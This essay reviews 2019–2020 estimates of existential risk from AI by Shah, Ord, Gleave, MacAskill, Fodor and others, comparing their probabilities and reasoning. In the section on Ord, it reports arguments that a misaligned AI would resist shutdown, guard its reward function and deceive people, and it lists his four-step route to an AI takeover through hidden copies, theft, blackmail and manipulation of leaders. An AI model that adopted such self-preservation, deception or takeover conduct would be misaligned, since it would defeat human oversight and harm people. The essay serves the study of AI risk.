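He had two further reasons, which he described as sketchier. He expected AI systems to use more human concepts, such as objects, causes and deception, as they became more capable, which would make the systems easier to inspect. For example, one part of a network might turn out to detect deception. He also doubted that future systems would divide neatly into a goal and a general intelligence that pursues it, as the classic arguments assume. The systems of 2019 looked to him more like collections of rules of thumb that training had happened to reward. He said this mostly lowered his confidence in the arguments for risk and didn't show that AI would be safe.

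A colleague, identified in the published exchange as DF, discussed the interview with Shah. DF agreed that people would notice deception early but thought they might wrongly believe they had fixed it, and that only one person in charge of a large team would have to make that mistake. Shah answered that shareholders, governments and colleagues constrain such people, though he granted that this didn't rule out the scenario.

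Another commenter argued that developers will take more risk than they should, because most of the harm from extinction would fall on other countries and future generations. Shah agreed, and said this was why he worked on alignment. He expected ordinary self-interest to prevent most disasters but still estimated the risk at 10%, whereas he thought people who gave the future its full weight would push it below 1%.

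### What the 90% referred to

Three later descriptions of Shah's answer differ from the question Bergal asked: AI Impacts' summary at the top of the transcript; Bergal (2019), *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, which announced the interview on 31 October; and Shah's newsletter.

| Source | What has a 90% chance |
|---|---|
| Bergal's question in the interview | Things go well by default, without additional safety research "or something like that" |
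| AI Impacts' summary | Without extra work by current longtermists, AI doesn't cause human extinction by "adversarially optimizing against humans" |
| Bergal's announcement | AI systems are safe without additional intervention |
| Shah's newsletter | AI doesn't cause an existential catastrophe without extra work by longtermists |

Longtermists give priority to the long-run future. "Adversarially optimizing" means that the AI pursues a goal that conflicts with what people want. An AI-enabled war or dictatorship would count against things going well, but the wording in AI Impacts' summary doesn't cover it.

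In the comments on Bergal's post, Wei Dai complained about these differences. If the 90% were correct under every wording, he argued, there would be almost no chance of AI turning out badly without causing extinction, which seemed much too confident. Shah replied that a note in the transcript limits the whole interview to AI systems pursuing goals that aren't ours, and that AI Impacts' wording was the best of the available options. He had asked for the note to be added after the conversation. The narrow reading was the first that came to mind, not a deliberate choice, and it covered the kind of risk he worked on.

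Dai then asked about existential catastrophes without extinction, such as AI corrupting human values or freezing them in place. Shah said his answer could be anywhere from nearly 0% to over 90%, depending on what people's "actual" values are taken to be, so his 90% estimate provides very little information about those outcomes. He was clearer about conflict between people and AI, accepting that it could end in an existential catastrophe that left some people alive, and that to be consistent he had to give this a probability of at most 10%.

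It is also unclear what "without additional intervention" means. Later in the interview, Shah described a world in which the AI safety field vanishes but its past work remains, and other conscientious AI researchers carry on as before. That world is less dangerous than one in which nobody tries to make AI safe.

The summary also describes the figure as his view before considering other researchers' opinions. Many of his colleagues were more worried, so considering their views might well have raised his estimate of the risk. He advised readers not to take the number too seriously, and said that on another day he might have answered 80% or 95%, but probably not 70% or 99%.

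### Whether 90% was "unusually large"

Bergal called Shah's 90% "unusually large" in her announcement. One commenter replied that she had given no evidence for this. He worried about an information cascade, in which people become more pessimistic because they hear that respected researchers are pessimistic, and others then follow them. He added that a 10% chance of catastrophe is high enough to make somebody choose a career in AI safety, so people in the field don't necessarily think the chance is higher.

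Bergal answered that it was her personal impression from conversations, mostly with people in the San Francisco Bay Area who were concerned about AI risk. She said she would welcome data and might add this qualification to the post. Another commenter had the same impression, particularly from people at MIRI. A third linked to experts who were more optimistic than the discussion suggested.

Whether a 10% risk is optimistic depends on the comparison group. It looks ordinary or even high beside the 5% median from the 2016 survey and 80,000 Hours' range of 1–10%, though the questions differ. It looks low beside a median of about 50% at MIRI, a figure that wouldn't have surprised Shah. He also thought even a 5% estimate would put him on the pessimistic side at the Future of Humanity Institute. In the interview he had described himself as optimistic for an alignment researcher and possibly pessimistic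 compared with the general public, which seems about right.

### Shah's figures for 2020

Shah's 10% estimate assumed no further work by longtermists. After Ord published *The Precipice*, Shah commented on Bergal's post with an estimate that included such work. He supposed it could halve the risk, to 1 in 20 (5%), a number he called "very made up, even more so than the 1 in 10". This estimate covered only misaligned AI. He thought a much larger effort than he expected might lower the risk only to about 1 in 25 or 1 in 30, because each additional researcher would achieve less.

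These figures depended on a gradual takeoff. In the interview, Shah also considered a discontinuous one, in which AI goes from below human level to far above it within a week. He put the chance of doom in that case at 70% or perhaps more, but said he endorsed this figure even less than the others because he didn't know what such a world would look like.

Later in the same discussion he realised that this possibility should raise his totals. He added about five percentage points to the risk without work by longtermists and about four to the risk with it, for totals of roughly 15% and 9%. Shah didn't say how likely he considered a discontinuous takeoff, but the revision implies a chance of about 8%. If the risk is 70% in that case and 10% otherwise, the overall risk is then about 15% (0.08 × 0.7 + 0.92 × 0.1 = 0.148). The revision also suggests that he thought safety work would help much less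 in a discontinuous takeoff, since he expected it to halve the original 10% but to remove only one of the five added points.

Shah's estimate of the risk with safety work nearly doubled because he had thought a little more about one scenario, not because of any development in AI. The commenter who had prompted him to elaborate joked that people might have to stop citing him as an optimist. Shah has since given other figures.

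### Gleave, Davis and Hanson

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Adam Gleave*, held on 27 August, Gleave said he was reasonably optimistic that things would work out without a separate AI safety movement. But he also gave a 60–70% chance that advanced AI, if people build it, would pose "a significant risk of harm" without such a movement, a number that looks far more alarming than Shah's. He thought the chance might fall to 30–40% if the movement kept growing at its current pace, and to 10–20% in the best case.

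The two statements are compatible because Bergal had asked for the chance that a significant risk exists, which can be high even if harm is unlikely. If a "significant risk" is a 10% chance of catastrophe, Gleave's 65% implies about a 6.5% chance of catastrophe from that risk, and if it is a 50% chance, about 33%. Bergal didn't define the phrase, so Gleave's figure can't be put on the same scale as Shah's.

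Gleave saw about a 10% chance that the AI safety problem was as hard as MIRI believed, in which case there was probably nothing people could do. He saw a 20–30% chance that AI developers would solve it anyway unless they were completely careless. In the remaining 60–70% of cases, safety research might make the difference. He was relatively optimistic mainly because he found the arguments for catastrophe unconvincing. He didn't see how a superintelligent machine would lead to everyone's death, since it would have to outwit all of humanity together and would start without property or legal rights.

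Davis gave the lowest figure. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Ernie Davis* (2019), he put the chance that autonomous AI would be one of humanity's major problems within the next 200 years at less than 1%. This figure excludes serious harm from people misusing AI, which he thought fairly likely. A major problem need not be a catastrophe, so his estimate for catastrophe must have been lower still. Davis believed that Bostrom and others overrated how much power intelligence brings, since Neolithic villagers could still kill a modern genius sent back to their village. He also thought it would not be very difficult to build a machine that can't stop people from turning it off.

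He was confident partly because he would have been surprised to see human-level AI within 50 years. He said startling progress in understanding would change that, and he would be impressed by a program that could answer questions about a simple story or a film. AI models now do this routinely, so at least that part of his case is much weaker than it was in 2019.

Hanson gave no probability in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). When Bergal asked him about a significant risk of harm, he argued instead that if thousands of enthusiasts predict disaster decades too early, the public won't listen when the danger is real. He expected human-level AI to take at least a century and perhaps several, and thought a hundred people studying the risk would be enough for now.

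Hanson also questioned how much worse a future with AI would be than one without it. He argued that human values have changed enormously over history and will go on changing, so our distant descendants may care about very different things from us even without superintelligent machines. Christiano measures the loss from unaligned AI against the future we would otherwise have had. If Hanson is right, that loss is smaller, even if unaligned AI is just as likely to be built.

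## Toby Ord's one in ten in The Precipice

Christiano and Shah gave their figures in conversation and warned people not to rely on them. Seven months later, in March 2020, Ord published his own in *The Precipice*, a book for general readers. One table lists his estimates of the chance that each of several dangers will cause an existential catastrophe within the next hundred years. Unaligned AI has the highest figure, at one in ten.

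| Source of danger | Ord's estimate | As a percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Unaligned AI | 1 in 10 | 10% |
| Engineered pandemics | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Unforeseen risks from human activity | 1 in 30 | 3.3% |
| Other risks from human activity | 1 in 50 | 2% |
| Nuclear war | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Climate change | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Other environmental damage | 1 in 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Naturally arising pandemics | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
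| All natural risks (supervolcanoes, asteroids, comets, exploding stars) | 1 in 10,000 | 0.01% |
| Total | 1 in 6 | 17% |

Ord's separate figures add up to about 19%. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 18%, close to his overall estimate of one in six. Without AI, that chance would be about 9%.

Ord has a good argument for his low estimate of natural risks, which AlterNet's *Why this philosopher fears we have a 1 in 6 chance* gives as one in 10,000 in total. Humans have survived for about 2,000 centuries. If nature had a 1% chance of wiping them out in each one, the chance of lasting this long would be about two in a billion (0.99^2000), so the true risk must be far lower. Humans have no comparably long record of surviving engineered diseases or AI.

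When Arden Koehler and Robert Wiblin interviewed Ord for the 80,000 Hours podcast (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris 2020, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*), Koehler noticed that his estimates tend to be higher for dangers with less precedent. Ord agreed that the two were connected, and added that a little new evidence could change the largest figures the most.

He also told them he had tried to keep the table separate from the book's scientific numbers, such as astronomers' estimates of asteroid strikes. The table contains his own judgements, and he doesn't think his arguments compel a reader to share them. He published them because the phrase "serious risk" could mean anything from one in a million to one in ten, and he thought it would be almost irresponsible to make readers guess which he meant.

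### Existential catastrophe, not extinction

Ord's one in ten includes outcomes in which people survive but humanity loses its potential. In the podcast by Wiblin and colleagues, he said that he wasn't claiming AI as an extinction risk. He thought that an AI which took over might keep people alive to serve its purposes rather than their own, since they could be the most interesting thing within its reach. On his view the chance of extinction from unaligned AI is therefore below one in ten, but he didn't say how far below. People often quote the figure as the chance that AI will kill everyone, and even the podcast's own list of topics describes it as Ord's estimate of AI "causing human extinction".

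Ord also dates a catastrophe from the moment when humanity can no longer prevent the loss, even if deaths come later or not at all. If a machine took permanent control in 2119, the catastrophe would therefore fall within his hundred years.

Ord had settled on the main figures well before the book came out. In EA Global's *Fireside Chat with Toby Ord (2018)*, he put all existential risk this century at one in six, with about 10% for AI and about 5% for biological threats. He called these numbers very rough and wondered whether he should give more weight to unknown dangers. In the book, he put engineered pandemics and unforeseen risks at 3.3% each, but kept the same estimates for AI and the total.

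### From intelligence to control

The forum post *The best way so far to explain AI risk* reproduces the thirteen pages in which Ord makes his case about AI. He begins with recent progress. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess from scratch, going from novice to grandmaster in four hours, and the same algorithm surpassed every human at Go within eight. Ord was more impressed by its generality than by its playing strength. That generality had revived the old ambition of building a machine that could match people at everything. He uses the 2016 survey to estimate when such a machine might be built, and then asks what would happen if somebody built one.

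Ord's answer starts from the position of other animals. Chimpanzees and blackbirds don't choose their own future, because humans are more intelligent and therefore more powerful. If humans built machines that surpassed them in almost every domain, they would give up the advantage that put them in charge. Ord thinks they should then expect to lose control, unless they had a very good plan for keeping it.

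One plan would be to give the machines human values. Ord uses reinforcement learning to explain why this is difficult. In this method, a system learns to produce results that earn it a reward, as specified by a "reward function". Designers can write the function themselves, for example by rewarding a program for points in an Atari game. The system can also infer it by watching an expert, for example by observing a drone pilot and learning that flying close to obstacles is bad.

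Ord doubts that either method will soon capture what people care about. Human values are too complex to write down, and nobody yet knows how to infer all of them from behaviour. People also disagree and change their minds, so even perfect observation would not settle whose values to use. He expects any near-term attempt to produce a flawed copy of human values, with important parts missing. In a weak system this might do little harm, but a more capable one could change the world much more, and the gap between what it pursued and what people wanted would grow. This problem arises even if the builders try to get human values right, and some may care mainly about winning wars or making money.

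Like Bostrom and Russell, Ord argues that a sufficiently intelligent system with the wrong values would resist being switched off. Being switched off would reduce the reward it collects, so it would resist even without fear or a survival instinct. For the same reason, it would protect its reward function and eventually take control from humanity. It would hide these aims before acting on them, which Bostrom called a treacherous turn.

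Sceptics sometimes joke that such a machine would have to be clever enough to conquer the world but too stupid to see that nobody wanted it to. Ord replies that the machine would see this and would deceive people for that reason. Researchers don't know how to build a system that notices that its goals differ from people's and responds by changing its own. His reply also applies to Goertzel's point that AI was getting better at learning complicated concepts, because a machine could understand human values in detail without pursuing them.

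This part of the case depends on the machine behaving like an agent pursuing goals. Shah doubted that future systems would separate so neatly into a goal and an intelligence serving it. Ord acknowledged in the podcast that he would be much less worried if advanced AI only answered questions and nobody could or would turn it into an agent.

### Routes to power

Ord thinks films have misled people into supposing that a machine would need robots to seize control. Hitler, Stalin and Genghis Khan did it with words, by persuading others to fight for them. He sketches one route that an AI could take over the internet:

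1. It hides thousands of copies of itself on poorly protected computers, so that people can't easily destroy it.
2. It takes over millions more machines, which gives it computing power.
3. It steals money from bank accounts, and uses payment, blackmail or propaganda to recruit people.
4. With the resources of a large criminal organisation, it escalates further, perhaps by improving its own intelligence, inventing weapons or manipulating the leaders of major powers.

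Human criminals have already done everything in the first three steps, though not all together on this scale. Ord calls the fourth more speculative. He offers the route as a lower bound because a much more intelligent machine might find a better one that people can't foresee.

The sketch is a fair answer to the claim that software could never threaten people physically, but it does less to address Gleave's doubt that a machine could outwit all of humanity together. Even a convincing account of how a takeover could happen doesn't show whether the chance of one is 2% or 20%.

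Another objection is that researchers won't build a machine if they can see that it would probably destroy them, and this objection grows stronger as the evidence of danger improves. Ord gives several reasons why somebody might build it anyway. People disagree about the risk, and those who think it smallest will be the ones who go ahead. Suppose ten laboratories could each build the machine, and each independently has a 20% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89%. A developer might also accept a 10% risk of disaster because it expected to collect most of the benefits while everyone shared the danger. Governments could restrain companies, but they are tempted in the same way, and Ord thinks compliance with a treaty between them would be even harder to verify than for biological weapons.

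Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that nuclear weapons were a discouraging precedent. Governments pursued them even though they could destroy both sides, and some planners considered that capacity an advantage.

### What Ord takes from the 2016 survey

Ord cites the survey by Grace and colleagues twice in *The best way so far to explain AI risk*. He first uses its forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), warning that they are better evidence of what experts find plausible than of when such machines will arrive. His argument depends only on the conclusion that researchers, on average, thought general AI more likely than not within a century.

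Ord returns to the survey to show that AI researchers share the concern about the danger, which Etzioni had called "very much a fringe argument". He names Russell and DeepMind's Shane Legg as prominent researchers who had warned of the danger, and cites the survey's results on Russell's argument, the priority of safety research and the chance of an "extremely bad" outcome. He finds the 5% median for that outcome remarkable, and asks in how many other fields the typical leading researcher would give such a chance of the field's ultimate goal turning out extremely badly.

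Ord reads the survey a little generously. He writes that 70% of respondents agreed with Russell's broad argument, but that 70% had only rated the problem as at least moderately important, and most respondents thought other work in AI was more valuable. He also calls the respondents leading researchers, although the survey somewhat under-represented senior people. But the survey is still good enough to answer Etzioni, because a possibility that half of the respondents gave at least a 5% chance is not a fringe concern.

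According to Ord, the two camps disagree less than they seem to. Both expected general AI to be decades away, and the worried camp mostly wanted research, not immediate regulation. He attributes part of the remaining dispute to different meanings of "conservative". At the 2015 Puerto Rico conference, everyone agreed to make conservative assumptions about progress, but half meant that AI might come disappointingly late and half that the danger might come early. Leo Szilard had described the same disagreement with Enrico Fermi over the atomic bomb. Fermi thought it conservative to play down the possibility, while Szilard thought it conservative to assume that the bomb would work and to take precautions.

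### A 50% chance times a 20% chance

In the podcast Ord divided his estimate into two factors. He saw about a 50% chance that people would create something more intelligent than humanity this century, and a 20% chance that, if they did, they would lose control of their future in a negative way:

0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1

For the first factor, he relied partly on his own knowledge of AI, which he had followed since his undergraduate degree in computer science. He also said that surveys of experts and of the public both gave about 50%, and that anyone with a very different number should have to justify it.

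The combined forecast in the survey Ord quotes reaches 50% in 2061, which implies more than 50% for the century, since almost sixty years would remain. Todd had taken 75% for the century from the same survey, which would make Ord's product 15%. But respondents asked about the full automation of labour gave it a 50% chance only after 122 years, which implies rather less than 50% within a hundred. Something "more intelligent than humanity" may also be harder to build than a machine that outperforms individual workers. So 50% was a reasonable compromise in 2020. It looks low now that AI has proved theorems that the respondents didn't expect from machines until about 2059. Raising the first factor to 90% and leaving the second unchanged would give 18%.

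The second factor is much harder to support. Ord's main reason was that the people trying to align AI with human values were finding it extremely difficult and were "not that hopeful about it", so he found it hard to put the chance of coming through safely above 80%.

Ord's 20% is four times the survey's 5% median, even though it covers fewer causes. The survey's figure covered every cause of an extremely bad outcome, including misuse. If Ord had used the survey's figures for both factors, he would have arrived at 2.5% (0.5 × 0.05).

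He could defend the difference by saying that alignment researchers understand this problem better than machine learning researchers in general, and they probably do. But many of them chose the subject because they already thought it difficult and dangerous, and they disagree with each other, as the gap between Shah and MIRI's staff shows. A figure of 20% is within the range of their views, but so are 10% and 40%.

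Wiblin thought 95% confidence that general AI would go well was a strong claim, given that nobody knows how it will work. The median respondent in 2016 came fairly close to this, with 95% on outcomes other than "extremely bad", though some of that 95% went to outcomes that were bad on balance. Koehler pointed out that Ord's position can also sound like a strong claim, because it requires a 20% chance that people will ruin their own future by doing something almost nobody wants.

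Ord answered by asking what probability to start from before there is much evidence. One common approach is to start with a tiny probability and require proof that it should be higher. He considered this useful in scientific debate, where it guards against false discoveries, but not for working out what is likely. He preferred to start with an overall impression and adjust it as evidence comes in. The starting point largely determines the answer until there is enough evidence for the two methods to converge. For AI, he saw no reason to start close to zero and thought the chance of losing control could reasonably be anywhere between 5% and 95%.

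Koehler worried that this would leave people with too much to fear, since they know least about dangers that nobody has thought of yet. Ord agreed that ignorance alone isn't enough. He would be a lot less concerned without the comparison between humans and other species, and without the arguments that a machine pursuing a goal would have reason to deceive people. This answers the objection in principle, because there are no comparable arguments for most imaginable disasters. But the 20% then depends on those arguments, and someone who finds them weak has no reason to start from it. James Fodor recalculated the risk later in 2020 and got a figure far below one in ten.

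The evidence constrains the result only loosely. Ord's own range of 5–95%, multiplied by a 50% chance that people build the machine, gives anything from 2.5% to 47.5%. The product can show a critic which factor to dispute, but it does not independently confirm the 10%. Ord had been giving about 10% since at least 2018, and he introduced the two factors as a way of looking at that figure.

### The response already counted

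Ord's estimates, including the one in ten, already allow for the efforts he expects people to make as the dangers become clearer. He writes in the book that he would otherwise have put them "substantially higher". Readers often mistake the one in ten for the risk if people carry on as they are.

Ord told Wiblin and colleagues that his business-as-usual estimate for all existential risks together was about one in three. He compared it to Russian roulette with two bullets in the gun, and thought humanity would probably remove one before pulling the trigger and could remove both with enough effort. In 2018 he had guessed a third to a half for business as usual, but said he hadn't really tried to estimate it.

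Ord gave no business-as-usual figure for AI alone. If the response he expected halves the risk from AI, as it halves the total, that figure would be about 20%. The effect on his AI estimate could be larger or smaller, but he named AI and engineered pandemics as the dangers he expected people to take more seriously. He thought the power of both technologies would become impossible to ignore, near misses would frighten people, and good arguments would persuade many of them even earlier.

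Near misses are hard to reconcile with the rest of Ord's case, in which a dangerous machine hides its intentions until people can no longer resist. Both are possible if weaker systems misbehave openly first, as Shah and Goertzel expected. If they don't, the response Ord allowed for may come too late, and his estimate of one in ten is too low by his own reasoning.

Given this allowance, anyone who lowers Ord's 10% because safety research is growing has probably counted some of that research twice. Ord's figure also measures something different from Shah's original 10%, which left out further work by longtermists. If both had been asked about a world that made no special effort, Ord would have given the higher figure.

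Ord included the response because a probability normally means the chance that something will actually happen, and because "business as usual" is hard to define. It could mean that spending on safety stays at its present level or keeps growing at its present rate. But he conceded that one in three might be the better headline figure. It comes closer to showing how much people could gain by acting, since he believed that a determined effort could remove most of the risk.

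### Wrong by a factor of three, or by more

Ord cautions that his estimates show only the right order of magnitude, and that each "could easily be a factor of 3 higher or lower". This means roughly 3% to 30% for AI and about 1% to 10% for engineered pandemics. These ranges overlap, so his estimates do not firmly establish that AI is the greater danger. Both ranges lie well above the 0.03% to 0.3% for nuclear war.

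Aird admired the book, and later built his database partly because of discussions about it. He thought a factor of three sounded surprisingly precise for this subject, and suggested that some of the estimates might be wrong by a factor of 10 or even 50. The true risk from AI can't be more than ten times Ord's figure, because ten times is already 100%, but it could be a hundredth of his figure or less.

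One reader replied that Aird was treating the numbers as measurements of something outside Ord's head. They are degrees of belief, and an existential catastrophe can happen only once, so nobody can check them against a frequency. On this reading, Ord was predicting that new information probably wouldn't change his estimates by more than a factor of three. The reader also suggested that the factor comes from rounding. Rounding to the nearest power of ten on a logarithmic scale changes a number by at most a factor of the square root of ten, or about 3.2, so having the right order of magnitude means being right to within a factor of about three.

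The point about rounding is correct, and it might explain a factor of three. But it doesn't fit the whole table, because one in 30 and one in 50 aren't powers of ten. The numbers can also be criticized even if they are beliefs. Ord defines the probability of an existential catastrophe as the credence humanity should have given its best evidence, and other people can judge how reasonable that credence is. Aird added that a person should also allow for mistakes in the argument itself, a point Ord had made in earlier papers.

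Ord's remarks in the podcast also support Aird. He imagined the chance of AI catastrophe that someone much better informed than anyone alive would assign. He didn't know that number, so he spread his belief over a broad range and took the average. Suppose he had thought there was a 90% chance that this expert would say 1%, and a 10% chance that they would say 91%. The average would be 10% (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.91). That would be the right number to act on today, but learning the expert's answer would move it by a factor of nine or ten either way. Ord's actual range was presumably less extreme, but an average over a broad range can easily move by more than a factor of three.

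Ord seems to have held the number more loosely than the caption to his table implies. He told the interviewers that 2% was "just not all that different" from his own estimate, although it differs by a factor of five. In the book he says much the same about one in 100. He has a point, because it wouldn't take much evidence to move between these estimates. Evidence only about five and a half times as likely if AI is safe as if it isn't would move a person from 10% to 2%, and evidence 11 times as likely would move them to 1%. In a subject with so little evidence, one good experiment or argument could do that.

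Ord also argued that people should act much the same whether the risk is 2% or 10%. This is true when deciding whether the danger deserves serious attention, but less true when choosing between causes, because at 2% unaligned AI would fall below engineered pandemics in his table. According to EA Global, Ord had said in 2018 that a twofold or fourfold difference in risk needn't settle that choice, since a person may be several times better suited to one field than the other.

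### Which AI disasters the figure covers

Aird's other complaint was that Ord never says exactly what "unaligned AI" includes. He listed several possibilities:

- A machine doesn't try to do what its operators want, as in Ord's main scenario.
- A machine does try, but makes a catastrophic mistake.
- A machine faithfully serves a malicious or power-hungry operator.
- A machine follows the values that people think they have, and these turn out to be the wrong ones.
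- AI causes a disaster indirectly, for example by making nuclear war more likely.

Ord concentrates on a machine seizing control because he finds it the most plausible route to an existential catastrophe. He also mentions "other threats": people gradually handing over more power to AI systems, and the deliberate misuse of very powerful ones. He adds that experts disagree about which of these is the greatest danger. Aird couldn't tell whether the one in ten covered all of these threats or left some out, and if it did, whether that was because Ord thought them negligible. He doubted that Ord thought so, since the table includes exploding stars at one in a billion.

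Ord was a little more specific on the podcast, where he described the 20% as the chance that humanity fails to remain in charge of its future after creating something more intelligent than itself. A slow slide into control by machines would fit that description, and so would an honest mistake that left machines permanently in control. It is less clear whether the description covers an honest mistake that killed everybody. It is also less clear whether it covers a dictator who used obedient machines to rule forever, because a human would still be in charge.

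A permanent dictatorship of this kind might belong in another row of the table. Ord counts dystopian scenarios among the "other" risks from human activity, which he puts at one in 50 altogether. If he included AI-enabled tyranny there, it shares that one in 50 with nanotechnology, dangerous scientific experiments, aliens and microbes brought back from other planets. If he didn't include it anywhere, his one in six for all existential risks is too low by whatever it would add.

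## Estimates of 2020 far below and far above one in ten

Ord said that 2% for AI was not very different from his own 10%. Other people who knew the same arguments gave estimates much further from his. In January 2020, two months before *The Precipice* came out, the philosopher William MacAskill put existential risk from all causes this century at 1%. In April, Buck Shlegeris, a researcher at MIRI, put the risk from AI alone at 50%. In May, James Fodor, who reviewed Ord's book, put the risk from unaligned AI at 0.05%, a thousandth of Shlegeris's figure.

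### MacAskill's 1%

MacAskill worked at Oxford, as Ord did, and had helped to found 80,000 Hours. He had previously put the risk at 20%. He told Wiblin and Harris (2020), in *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*, that he had reached that figure by deferring to Ord, whose judgement he respected. It was therefore not independent support for Ord's estimate. MacAskill arrived at 1% when he thought the question through himself for a book about future generations.

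He started with the risk a person should expect before considering any particular technology, and several arguments led him to a range of 0.1–1%. Judging by the past century or the past 20 years, he wouldn't have put the risk above 0.1%. People accept a risk of death of perhaps 0.1–1% from things like driving, but rarely more. In his view, they also tend to be too cautious about new technology, which has seldom killed large numbers of people. He also recalled that Metaculus forecasters gave about a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe killing more than 95% of humanity by 2100, and extinction is even less likely. That argument has since weakened, because the site's weighted forecast of near-extinction from AI alone had reached 3.39% by September 2023.

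MacAskill also argued from self-interest. Lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save, on average, 3 million of the 300 million people in the United States. He reckoned this should be worth many trillions of dollars to Americans even if they cared nothing for foreigners or future generations. If the risk were high, governments would be making an absurdly bad decision. But the argument only works if governments notice the danger and roughly agree on its size. 80,000 Hours thought in 2017 that the world was spending about $10 million a year on AI safety. Such low spending could mean that the risk was tiny or that no government had done the calculation.

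He made an exception for war, when countries do act against their own interests, and attributed about 90% of the risk to it. The most convincing story of an AI takeover he could construct was a war between the United States and China in which the losing side hands its automated army over to an AI.

Wiblin told MacAskill that 99% confidence in survival seemed "massively overconfident" for such a chaotic period. But he agreed that it is very hard to kill everyone. Some people would probably survive a pandemic or a nuclear war through luck or distance, and he found MacAskill's figure plausible if they left AI aside. He thought only an AI that hunted down the survivors could plausibly kill everyone. He put the chance that AI would either do so or take decisions out of human hands at more than 1% by itself.

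MacAskill was unconvinced by the published arguments about AI. He described Bostrom's classic account as one in which people give a command to an extremely powerful agent, which takes it literally and ruins everything. He objected that, in practice, developers start with a weak system and make it more capable bit by bit, and can watch it, switch it off and start again. He added that machine learning had become fairly good at fuzzy concepts, such as what counts as a cat.

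By 2020 many safety researchers had moved on to other arguments. Christiano expected slightly misaligned systems to gradually acquire more power. Researchers at MIRI worried that training might produce a system with goals of its own, much as evolution produced humans who don't try to have as many children as possible. MacAskill thought these might turn out to be good arguments, but Christiano's case consisted of a couple of blog posts, and MacAskill wanted more than that before he believed in an existential risk. Wiblin suggested that when a technology could change almost everything, people may well sense that it matters before they work out how. MacAskill answered that existential risks are very rare. Without a strong argument, he said, AI might be as important as electricity or steel but not an existential risk.

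MacAskill described the 1% as existential risk, but most of his reasons concern the difficulty of killing everyone, so it is unclear how much the figure covers. Later in the interview he worried about a dictator who uses AI, or even cloned successors, to hold power indefinitely. Under Ord's definition, such a permanent dystopia is an existential catastrophe, and the difficulty of killing everyone would not prevent it.

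### Whether this century is special

MacAskill's doubts about AI were part of a broader doubt that the present is an extraordinary time. *Are we living at the most influential time in history?* (MacAskill, 2019) examined the "hinge of history" hypothesis that we live at the most influential time ever. He defined the most influential time as the one at which an extra unit of resources, spent directly rather than invested, would do the most for the long-run future. If AI were about to permanently determine humanity's fate, this century would be a strong candidate for that time.

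He began with a prior, the probability a person should give the hypothesis before looking at the evidence. If civilisation has a 0.01% chance of lasting a trillion years, its expected future is at least a million centuries. If each century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for ours is one in a million. Considering only the first tenth of that period raises it to one in 100,000.

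MacAskill then multiplied the prior odds by a Bayes factor to get the new odds. A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. He supposed that people at the hinge of history would certainly see signs of it, and that people at other times would see equally good signs 1% of the time. He thought 1% was, if anything, too low, since people who lived through the birth of Christianity, the Reformation or the world wars could all have believed their own time was decisive. The Bayes factor is then 100 (1 ÷ 0.01), which raises 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. He would have needed a factor of more than 10,000 to reach one in ten. He settled on 0.1–1% after allowing for ways in which the present clearly is unusual, such as its rapid economic growth.

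Ord replied in the comments that the argument depended mostly on the prior. He thought early centuries should get more weight, because an event such as extinction can't happen later if it has already happened. He used Laplace's rule of succession, which gives a chance of 1/(*n* + 2) that something will happen in the next period after *n* periods without it. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for this century is about 1 in 2,000. Ord preferred to count people instead of years. About a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, and on that basis his prior was about 5%, or 2.5% with a slightly different rule.

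The table applies the same evidence to three of these priors. MacAskill attributed a Bayes factor of roughly 3 to a randomised trial that just reaches statistical significance.

| Prior | Result with a Bayes factor of 3 | Result with a Bayes factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 (MacAskill) | 0.003% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 2,000 (Ord, counting centuries) | 0.15% | 4.8% |
| 5% (Ord, counting people) | 14% | 84% |

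Two people who agree completely about the strength of the evidence can therefore end up at 0.1% and 84%.

MacAskill answered that Ord's rule gives silly results for similar questions. For example, the first human would have had to assign a 50% chance to being the strongest person of all time, even while expecting billions of successors. Ord said he wouldn't use the rule for such cases, but he conceded that, if time is counted in centuries, it implies only a 1 in 2,001 chance that the decisive event would not have happened by now, which he agreed "reflects poorly on the prior". His main point was that the prior should fall over time, whatever the exact rule. He also thought MacAskill's prior led to too strong a conclusion, since it all but rules out extinction or permanent lock-in next century even after a person has considered the evidence, but he didn't regard this as a decisive objection.

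MacAskill's prior is also less relevant to his 1% estimate than it seems. In a correction he added in March 2020, he explained that he meant a chance of 1/*n* if civilisation lasts *n* centuries. This counts against the combined claim that our century is decisive and that an enormous future follows, but not against a high chance of humanity dying out soon, because *n* would then be small. His low estimate of existential risk therefore has to rest on the arguments he gave Wiblin about past experience, self-interest and the weakness of the case for AI risk.

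He later turned the essay into an academic paper. According to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary*, he still found the evidence too weak to overcome the low starting probability. *Some initial thoughts on "Are We Living At The Hinge Of History"?* criticises the paper for giving no numbers for either this starting probability or the result.

### Fodor's four steps

Fodor complained that Ord gave no derivation of his 10% in a book of more than 400 pages, which left critics nothing to check. Fodor's own calculation had four steps. Shah replied in the comments with two sets of numbers, one for Fodor's scenario, in which a single AI takes over, and one for a scenario Shah found more plausible, in which many AI systems take over together.

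| Step | Fodor | Shah, single AI | Shah, many AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| People build AI that outperforms humans at essentially everything within a century | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| It gains the power to take over | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| It has a reason to take over | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| It wipes out humanity or keeps control permanently | 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Product | 0.05% | 1.2% | about 8% |

Fodor and Ord gave the same probability that people would build the machine. Their 200-fold disagreement comes entirely from their estimates of what would happen afterward. Ord gave a 20% chance of disaster, while Fodor's last three steps multiply to 0.1%.

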